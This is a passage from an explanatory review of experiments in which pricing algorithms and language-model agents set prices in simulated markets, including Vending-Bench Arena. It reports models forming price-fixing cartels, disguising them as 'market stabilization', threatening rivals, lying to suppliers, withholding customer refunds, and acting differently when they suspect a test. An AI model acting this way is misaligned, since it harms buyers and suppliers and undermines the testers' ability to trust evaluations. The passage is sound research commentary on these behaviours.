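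The seller with less data had access to less of its competitor's price history. Keppo and colleagues expected this to weaken collusion because a seller that can't detect cheating can't credibly threaten to punish it. They attribute the low prices against Q-learning sellers to a failure of communication, in which the algorithm doesn't respond to high prices as an invitation to cooperate.

A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, although the sellers took much longer to settle on it. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Regulators therefore can't assume that variety among sellers will always protect buyers.

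The jump to 36 per cent with three sellers seems odd, since more competitors should make collusion harder. Part of the jump may come from changes in the benchmark prices. In the standard market, adding a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.00. If Keppo and colleagues measured each premium against the competitive price for that number of sellers, three sellers charged about 1.86 and two charged about 1.80. Three sellers also took longer to reach their price. With five sellers, no lasting collusion appeared before the experiment ended.

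### What a seller can see

Bichler and colleagues used a market for identical products in which the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 customers. Each item costs the seller 0.10, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Competition should drive the price down almost to cost.

Most standard pricing algorithms end up at competitive prices. The researchers paired seven of them in every combination, including with copies of themselves, for 10 million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 finished at competitive prices. UCB picks the price whose profit could plausibly be highest, and two copies of it stayed close to the highest price allowed. PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that aims for long-run reward, usually ended at competitive prices, so looking ahead isn't enough to produce high prices.

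Language-model sellers could leave buyers with little of the gain from trade or nearly all of it, depending on the design of the experiment. When two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and named one price every round, buyers kept only 15 per cent of the total gain. In another design, the copies saw only summaries of their own results. Each gave a probability for each possible price, and the software used these to draw the actual prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept 95 per cent of the gain in that design.

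These two designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the parts one at a time in the standard market with two different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the raw history with a summary roughly halved the price index. Combining both changes with probabilities and a 50-round interval lowered it to 0.13. These effect sizes are rough because each version had five runs, and single runs varied widely.

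The models' notes changed in the same way. When the models received raw prices, including the rival's, 96 to 99 per cent of their notes were about the rival's behaviour, for instance how to avoid a price war. When they received only summaries of their own results, 3 to 6 per cent were.

Hiding a rival's prices makes cheats harder to catch, and it also removes a number that the model could copy. Either effect could explain why the cartel breaks up, since Tran and Yu's trained models readily copied prices from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows which information matters, but not what the models use it for.

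### Setting a high price and undercutting it

Bichler and colleagues also put sellers with different designs in the same market. In one run, a seller that saw raw histories faced one that saw summaries and gave probabilities, and each could see the other's price. After about 45 volatile rounds, the raw-history seller settled on the ceiling price of 0.36, which it charged throughout the last 100 rounds. Its rival also charged 0.36 in two-thirds of those rounds, and one step less, about 0.347, in the rest.

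When both sellers charge 0.36, they split the customers and earn 130 each. When one lowers its price by a step, it gets every customer and earns 247, while the other earns nothing. The undercutting seller ended up with 66 per cent of the profit. The other never responded to these cuts, and the two together still earned 98 per cent of what a monopolist would. The effect on buyers was nearly that of a perfect cartel, but there was no sign of the punishment that is supposed to hold a cartel together.

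Bichler and colleagues call the pattern anchor-and-harvest. One seller holds or repeatedly restores a high price, and another profits by pricing just below it. When they hid the rival's price from the summary seller, the pattern turned into a cycle. The raw-history seller raised its price to a high level, and the summary seller followed from below, guided only by its own sales. The raw-history seller occasionally undercut the summary seller to win back customers, then raised its price again. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, still far above cost, and the summary seller took 71 per cent of the profit. Hiding the rival's price had lowered prices much more reliably when the sellers were identical.

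Prices can also rise without any threat. In another run, the rival followed a fixed rule: it raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the language model matched the rival's price exactly. The two split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rival raised its price again. Both prices had reached the ceiling by round 21.

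The high prices collapsed when a rival undercut too aggressively. Against an algorithm that learned quickly from the language model's prices and stayed a step or two below them, the language model earned only 29 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds it gave up its high price, and both sellers fell to about 0.19. In the three-seller runs that combined raw-history and summary designs, prices ended at or near the competitive level, but four raw-history sellers all settled at the ceiling. Each setup was run only once, so these results don't show how often such outcomes occur.

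Sellers may also adopt language models for reasons other than raising prices. The summary design, with its 25-round updates, took 71 to 72 per cent of the profit against each of four standard algorithms over 2,000 rounds, with ten runs for each. It did this mostly by charging less while the other algorithm was still experimenting. In those markets, buyers kept 72 to 84 per cent of the gain from trade.

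### Four companies' models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the standard market to four sellers and used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All four had reasoning at the lowest setting. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The profit index below is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit.

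| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
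| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

In 14 of GPT's 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, where most customers stop buying, so its low profit isn't evidence that it competed. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to keep its price close to the other sellers' prices, so the whole market followed whichever seller had last changed its price.

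Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, before seeing any results. The prompt gave a cost of 1.00 and allowed prices from 0 to 5.00, so 2.50 is the middle of the allowed range and 3.00 is halfway between cost and the maximum. The models may have simply picked these midpoints. Prices then fell in most markets, but four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00. Each seller in those four earned less than half the competitive profit, yet described the situation in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

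Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. Prices did differ widely between models given the same prompt, but "property of the model in this set-up" would be more accurate, because other experiments have changed the same model's prices by changing its prompt or the information it receives. It is also doubtful how much of this is collusion in the strict sense, because Gemini and Claude, the two models with the most profitable markets, rarely responded to undercutting by lowering their own prices. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent. This is a weaker test than a forced 10 per cent cut, since many of the undercuts may have been only a cent or two.

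Mixing models from different companies did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets had an average profit index of 31 per cent and the single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixtures with Gemini but not GPT tended to be more profitable than the average of the single-model markets they combined, while mixtures of Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to be less profitable. The market with one of each model fell furthest, to 2 per cent. This drop is not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested, although Lee calls it significant. GPT had a clearer effect, since two GPT sellers were enough to stop almost any market from settling.

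In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which undercut it by a few cents and took its customers. This is the anchor-and-harvest pattern again, now supported by more runs. It also creates a legal problem, because the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits from it.

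Having more sellers gives little protection against high prices on its own. Four patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged 11 per cent above the competitive price, but Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44 per cent above it.

### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Garra compared three remedies for high prices in games with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any remedy, all seven games with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price. Six of seven still did with the warning about monitoring, and three of seven did with the hidden penalty.

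The penalty imitates the damages that a cartel might have to pay. Each round, the software adds a seller's overcharge to a running total. It then multiplies that total by a chance of detection, which grows with the average price in the market, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. The penalty lowered prices more than a direct warning did, even though it was small. In the last 50 rounds, it averaged less than 5 per cent of profit under the profit prompt, and the average price came within about 2 per cent of the competitive level.

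Adding a third seller had the largest effect. This seller did not try to compete and charged a random price around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding it lowers the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38, but they charged even less, 1.33 with the profit prompt and 1.29 with the undercutting prompt. Their prices ended at or below 1.38 in all 14 games.

Garra can't establish whether the random prices disrupted an understanding between the two sellers or just gave them more competition. The remedy is also impractical, since a regulator would have to run a shop and sell real goods. Prices below the competitive level are a sign of poor pricing, because either seller could have earned more by charging more. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each version had only seven games.

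As another remedy, Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces give pricing software delayed or summarised data about competitors instead of their exact recent prices. This costs less than running a shop and follows from their strongest result. But it worked best when every seller had the same restricted data, and a marketplace can't easily stop sellers from looking up rivals' prices on their public pages.

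## Simulated markets in which the agents can make agreements

Two sellers that can't talk can fail to reach the most profitable price even when both want a high one, as two copies of GPT-5.2 did in one of Tran and Yu's games. Messages make it easier to coordinate, because one seller can propose a price and the other can accept it. But each seller still has an incentive to undercut the other, and it can also use messages to promise a price it doesn't intend to charge or to threaten a rival that hasn't yet done anything.

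In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues studied language-model sellers in a simulated double auction, where sellers post the prices they would accept, buyers post the prices they would pay, and a trade takes place when a buyer's price is at least as high as a seller's. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on outside pressure, such as oversight or an urgent demand from someone in authority.

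### Rival vending machines at one site

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and much less controlled simulation that gives the models more to agree about. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The site costs $2 a day, and a model that misses this payment for more than ten days in a row is out of business. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

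Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' vending machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored only on its own bank balance. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells each model to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" as its primary goal, and says that only the final balance will count.

Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the payoffs resemble those in Bichler and colleagues' market for identical products. Suppose, for example, that three sellers agree to charge $2.50 for the same drink, which costs them $1 a can, and 90 customers a day each buy one can from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three keep the agreement, each sells 30 cans and makes $45 a day. If one drops its price to $2.45, it sells all 90 cans and makes $130.50, an extra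 $85.50 a day until the others respond.

Now suppose the others respond by cutting their prices almost to cost. Nobody makes any money, so the cheat loses the $45 a day it would have made under the agreement. If the others respond after one day, a two-day price war is enough to make the cheating unprofitable. If they take a week to notice, the cheat has gained $598.50, and the price war has to last 14 days.

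A truce is therefore worth little when rivals seldom check each other's prices, when the year is nearly over, or when the victims of cheating accept a new truce after a few days. They have a reason to accept, because a price war costs them money too, and a seller that expects this can cheat again.

### Who proposed the cartels

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised the first widely reported cartel in a simulated market, in February 2026. According to Claude World, the model recruited all three of its rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they agreed, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

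Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also directed its rivals to expensive suppliers and resold goods to those that were badly short of stock. A rival that pays more for its drinks can't cut its prices as far, so this advice would have helped Opus 4.6 whether or not the agreement held. If Opus 4.6 knew the suppliers were expensive, its advice was deceptive, but it wasn't a betrayal.

Andon Labs reported that two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct.

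In one game, Opus 4.8 received a proposal to coordinate prices. The simulation includes a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, so Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it. It decided that the rules allowed price coordination, accepted the proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals that charged less than the agreed price. It warned one competitor, Eastport, that it and its partner Jordan had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast Eastport in a price war, then asked Eastport to restore its old prices. Researchers studying silent sellers had to force price cuts to find out whether a rival would punish them, whereas Opus 4.8 stated the punishment in advance. But making a threat did not commit it to acting, so the message is evidence that Opus 4.8 understood how to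 enforce a cartel, and weaker evidence that it would have fought the price war.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, was more inclined to start a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 made every initial proposal to collude. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games are too few to establish a difference between models, as Andon Labs acknowledges. In its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The Arena games also suggest that Fable 5 was the more collusive of the two, so it probably was, but the exact rates are unreliable.

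Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make proposals. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

### Broken truces

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed under pseudonyms in a simulated vending competition. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the invented example, a seller that persuades its rivals to stay at $2.50 and then charges $2.45 takes all their customers, so a seller can propose a minimum price with the intention of undercutting it. The best evidence of whether GPT-5.6 Sol intended this would be its private reasoning just before the proposal.

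Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

These counts don't show what share of its agreements each model broke. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, and a model that makes more agreements has more to break. If Opus 5 had joined 40 truces and GPT-5.6 Sol only three, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the less reliable partner. The count does show that Opus 5 repeatedly found partners for truces, whether new or the same ones again. Its rivals' willingness to make new truces would have meant that Opus 5 lost less by breaking each one.

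At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. TechRepublic reports that the model still moved towards similar schemes later, including proposals to set price floors or have each machine sell different products.

Some press reports made this strategy look more profitable than it was. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance in the competition, at $11,182, but Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average in the single-player version. TechFeed puts the Arena balances at about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. On these figures GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, about $400 ahead of Opus 5. Opus 5's single-player average has a margin of about $2,100 on either side, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

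### A round without cartels

The newest round, from September 2026, had no cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times over its games and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude either.

| Model | Arena round | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
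|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Every model in the table made less money with rivals nearby, with drops ranging from about 12 per cent for Opus 5.5 to about 37 per cent for Opus 5. The three July competitors finished with about $17,600 combined, despite a cartel in every game. The September competitors finished with about $26,600 combined without any cartels. The September models were also better at running the business, so this doesn't show that cartels lose money. But a successful cartel should have protected its members from the effect of competition, and there is no sign of that in the July balances. The July truces kept breaking, so they didn't keep prices up for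 long.

Opus 5.5 did, however, lie to suppliers about the prices it had been paying. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts.

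GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

These findings use a stricter test than Duffy and colleagues' judges applied to promises in Diplomacy. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. The multiplication by 0.79 clearly meets this standard. The same standard would be useful for judging broken truces, where a model may have forgotten an agreement it made several hundred messages earlier.

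### Whether misconduct pays

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but honesty did not cause most of its losses. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run spent more than $9,000 on a worthless upgrade to a "membership". It left its machine mostly empty, and it refused to lower the price of Coke even after customers stopped buying.

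Opus 4.8 may have paid more partly because it was more honest with suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7, which was willing to lie to suppliers, bargained them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40 per cent discount in the same simulation by falsely claiming to order exclusively from one supplier.

Still, several models have done well without such tactics. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it won with clean tactics. Altman is not a neutral source, but Andon Labs found that the competing prices GPT-5.5 mentioned to suppliers were real. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest single-player balance of any model, never lied.

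The models that cheated customers out of refunds also did so for small sums. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead. Even if Sol paid all $655 in a single game, refusing would have added less than a tenth to the typical balance for that game.

Fable 5's proposals didn't help it much either, since it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which joined its cartels, and GPT-5.5, which refused to join. GPT-5.5 may have profited from the cartels' high prices, as the undercutting sellers did in the markets without messages, or it may just have run its machine better.

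### Incentives, training and the instruction to make money

The Arena's scoring can't by itself explain which models collude. All of them had the same aim, the largest final balance, yet Opus 4.6 recruited three rivals, Fable 5 made every first proposal, GPT-5.5 turned them all down, and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion thirty times, two months after Opus 5 had joined cartels in every game. The models faced different rivals in each round, which surely affected how many offers they received. But this can't explain much of Opus 5.5's record, because Opus 5.5 considered colluding thirty times and so had plenty of opportunity.

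The differences between successive Claude models must therefore come largely from their training. Collusion fell with Opus 4.8, rose again with Fable 5 and disappeared with Opus 5.5, so there is no consistent trend. Opus 5.5 was still willing to lie to suppliers, so Anthropic's training seems to have discouraged collusion in particular, or taught the model to recognise it, rather than making it more honest in general.

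The words the models use for their schemes are easier to trace. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival it called Owen, reasoning that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". No payoff in the game depended on what Fable 5 called the agreement in its private reasoning. Such wording does matter to people accused of running cartels, and a model that has read about them could have learned both price fixing and the excuses people make for it.

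It is less clear whether the prompt asked for any of this. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argued in a talk that its simulations reveal misconduct nobody requested. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), he compares the situation to tax fraud. Someone who gets away with it keeps more money, so an ordinary wish for profit can make fraud attractive without any instruction to commit it.

But a prompt under which only the final balance counts differs from the profit target a real manager receives. She also knows that the company expects her to obey the law and would fire her if she didn't. In online discussions of the earlier rounds, critics quoted a stronger instruction, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Some argued that a well-behaved model may play such a game ruthlessly, just as it may bluff in Diplomacy. Others replied that a model with its own ethical standards should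 keep to them whatever the prompt rewards.

The models' reasoning supports each side in a different case. Opus 4.8 concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination and treated it as a business strategy, which is close to following instructions. Fable 5 recognized that price fixing was wrong and looked for a way to disguise it, which suggests it did not believe the prompt allowed it. Andon Labs could help settle the question by rerunning the same games with one added sentence telling the models to obey competition law. If a model then stopped colluding, its earlier collusion was probably a response to the lack of such an instruction, but that could not excuse a model that continued.

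### Models that suspect a simulation

Many of these models realised, or at least suspected, that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this may treat the Arena as a game and behave better in a real shop, where its customers would lose real money. If so, the cartels in the Arena would make such models seem more dangerous than they are.

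Suspicion can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In one case, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks that it generally refused out of fear of consequences, including penalties that the designers might have built into the simulation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". A model that stays honest only for fear of a hidden penalty is riskier than one that refuses on principle, even though their prices would look the same.

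This problem is most serious for Opus 5.5's clean record on cartels. Andon Labs had been publishing accounts of cartels in this simulation for months before the model appeared, so it could have learned from them what the testers look for. But Andon Labs had also published many examples of models lying to suppliers and refusing refunds, and Opus 5.5 still did both, which is some evidence against this explanation. A model that behaved well only because of the testers should have avoided those behaviors too, unless it thought the testers cared much more about cartels.

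Andon Labs noticed a similar unevenness in Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. They speculate that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect the offence, since fraud leaves clearer evidence than a quiet understanding on prices. That would be worrying, but training may simply have given Fable 5 more practice at refusing insurance fraud, which is a familiar crime with an obvious name. The testers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the chance of detection while keeping the offence the same.

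### A market without law

Real cartels face fines, lawsuits and sometimes prison, and in many countries the first member to confess can often escape punishment. The Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour but no court or competition authority, so its agents lack one of the main reasons not to collude. They also have one less reason to distrust each other, since no cartel member can turn in the others in return for leniency.

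The models took the lack of penalties and rules into account. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring emails about refunds and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Opus 4.8 looked for a rule against price coordination and went ahead when it found none. Both cases suggest that a penalty would have changed the models' behavior, as Garra's hidden penalty did for sellers that couldn't talk.

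But a penalty for making agreements, unlike one that depends on high prices, would also give the agents a reason to hide them. Fable 5 was already looking for a harmless-sounding name for its cartel in a market that had no fines for collusion.

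## Experiments that change the training or the framing

Renaming a cartel does not change what its members earn, so a player that cared only about money would behave the same whether the arrangement was called price fixing or "market stabilization", a term Claude Fable 5 considered. Several researchers have tested models by changing a game's story or labels while keeping its payoffs fixed. Others have kept the game fixed and changed the model's training.

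### One game under two stories

In this invented example, two players each choose once, at the same time, and earn the points in the table. The points are the same as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and only the story differs.

| This player's points | Story about two rival firms | Story about two friends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both firms keep to a limit on advertising | Both friends bring food to share |
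| 0 | This firm keeps to the limit, the rival breaks it | This friend brings food, the other brings none |
| 5 | This firm breaks the limit, the rival keeps to it | This friend brings none, the other brings food |
| 1 | Both firms break the limit | Neither friend brings food |

If the player expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* points on average and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q* more. The story about friends might raise *q* from 0.2 to 0.9, but that would only increase the advantage of defecting from 1.2 points to 1.9. A player that cooperates with the friend and defects against the firm must therefore be responding to something other than the points.

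This test doesn't work for every game. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 4 points to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, hunting the stag is better when the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. A story about friends could make the other hunter seem that likely to join in, so even a purely calculating player might change its move.

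In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. They combined four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with five stories, such as a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends. Each model played each combination 300 times.

GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. In most of the stories, it cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. But in the story about friends, it cooperated every time in all four games. It often justified this by citing the value of a long relationship, although the description of the game ruled one out. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people also played the same game differently depending on whether it was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community project.

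However, the story about friends described them as trying to reach a compromise, which GPT-4 may have taken as an instruction to cooperate. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the stories than on the payoffs, but it also played poorly, usually defecting even in a game where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

### Changing only the labels

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed much less of the text. Copies of four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers first removed the name of the game, then replaced every payoff *x* with 2*x* + 1, which leaves the best moves unchanged. Finally, they renamed the options Circle and Square.

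| Version of the game | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options also renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The table shows how often the first player cooperated when the models answered without reasoning first. The three larger models almost always cooperated when one option was called Cooperate, and did so much less when it was called Circle or Square. In a repeated game, a calculating player might treat the word as a hint about what its partner will do, so this result is a little harder to interpret than the single-round one. But a hint could hardly explain the smallest model's behavior. It almost always defected when the prompt named the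 prisoner's dilemma, and almost always cooperated when the prompt left out the name and the payoffs were larger. Its defection, which had looked like sound strategy, was apparently a response to the name of a famous game in which the textbook advice is to defect.

Removing familiar wording did not reveal an underlying skill at strategy, either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. The best of the four models, the larger Qwen, played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them, and the larger Llama did so in none. These models seem to have depended on familiar words for their selfish play as much as for their cooperation.

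When a larger model played the named game against the small Llama, which defected, both soon defected in nearly every round. The word Cooperate was therefore enough to get two large models to cooperate, but it did not keep a large model cooperating with a partner that defected.

#### Where the cooperation arises in the network

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the small Llama with the logit lens, a technique that converts the network's state after each layer into a provisional answer. The provisional answer favoured defection through the first 24 of 32 layers, then swung to a 95 per cent probability of cooperating, and fell back to 39 per cent in the last layer. The late swing did not occur when the options were called Circle and Square. It did occur, at a different size, in a version of the model without instruction training, so it seems to come from pretraining on human text.

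The researchers could move the model from certain defection to a 92.5 per cent probability of cooperating by adjusting one component of the network's state. This shows that the component can control the choice, but it may not be the only one that can, or the one the model normally uses. When the researchers repeated their search on new prompts, they found a different component, which had far less effect.

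They also claim that the last-layer correction matches how three models behave when reasoning step by step, but this doesn't fit their results. The larger Llama had the most cooperative final readout, at 82 per cent, but defected in nearly every round when it reasoned first. The finding about labels doesn't depend on this claim.

Neutral labels may not stop newer models from recognising a famous game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with abstract names for the options. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of rounds, Gemini 3 Pro in 56.8 per cent and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5 per cent. Some of the models' written answers still discussed cooperation and defection, so those models had recognised the game from its payoffs.

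All 25 models received the same prompt, so the large differences must come from how the developers built and trained them. Anthropic's models all cooperated in 69 to 72 per cent of rounds, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. A high rate isn't necessarily good for everyone else, because models can also cooperate at customers' expense, as Opus 4.6 did when it recruited three rivals into the vending-machine cartel.

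### Before and after post-training

Models from different companies differ in almost everything, so comparing them can't show which part of the training matters. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compared versions of the same model, using seven families of open models. Each family had a base model (which had only been through pretraining), a version trained further on example answers, and a version then trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games against each other for 200 rounds.

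In one game, players can put a unit into a shared pool, which grows and is divided equally among them. In another, each of three players can take a loss to give the other two a benefit. The first two columns of results show how often the models contributed or gave when doing so was most and least worthwhile for the group, respectively. The last column averages six games.

| Version | Shared pool | Donation game | Change in cooperation when 40 past rounds are visible instead of 2 |
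|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% to 57% | 54% to 54% | −1 point |
| Trained on examples | 43% to 34% | 16% to 13% | −8 points |
| Also trained on preferences or rewards | 42% to 31% | 12% to 9% | −11 points |

Post-training seems to have made the models less cooperative, especially when they could see a long history. Liu and colleagues call the drop in cooperation with longer histories the "memory curse" and find that post-training made it worse in six of the seven model families. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covers only seven families, and the confidence interval for the added drop after training on examples barely excludes zero.

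But the base models may not have been cooperative to begin with. In the donation game they gave about 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, whether their gifts were worth 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. In another game they volunteered for a costly task more often when the cost was lower, so their choices were not always random. Still, some of the fall in cooperation could mean that the trained models had started to respond to the payoffs.

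The trained models didn't use the payoffs well, however. In the prompt, the chance of another round was 99 per cent and the models' goal was to earn long-run points. By the grim-trigger calculation, players can sustain giving in the donation game if the discount factor is at least the cost of giving divided by the benefit. That threshold is 0.42 in the most generous version and 0.91 in the least, both below 0.99, so patient players could have kept giving in every version. The trained models mostly refused to give and earned fewer points than the base models.

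This decline in cooperation doesn't look like emergent conduct, because most of the added sensitivity to history appeared after training on examples, which teaches a model to imitate good answers and doesn't reward it for winning games. The trained models may have been more closely following the instruction to earn points, or the examples may have taught them a more guarded way of reasoning. Post-training doesn't always reduce cooperation. In one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions made the model more cooperative again.

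#### Responding to the past when there is no future

Liu and colleagues also gave trained models a single decision in the shared-pool game and told them it was the last round. Contributing then loses points whatever the others do, and nobody can punish or reward the choice later. A player that cared only about points would contribute nothing and ignore earlier rounds. The models contributed about half the time when no past rounds were visible, and about 35 per cent of the time when they could see the record of earlier play.

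People also often contribute less after others have let them down. The models' response can't have come from calculating about the future, so it is decent evidence of inherited behavior, although the effect of the record varied a lot between model families.

The amount of history a model sees can also change its choices in ways that resemble neither calculation nor human habit. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 99 per cent of rounds of one dilemma when it could see three past rounds, but in none when it could see five. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in nearly every round regardless of how many past rounds it could see.

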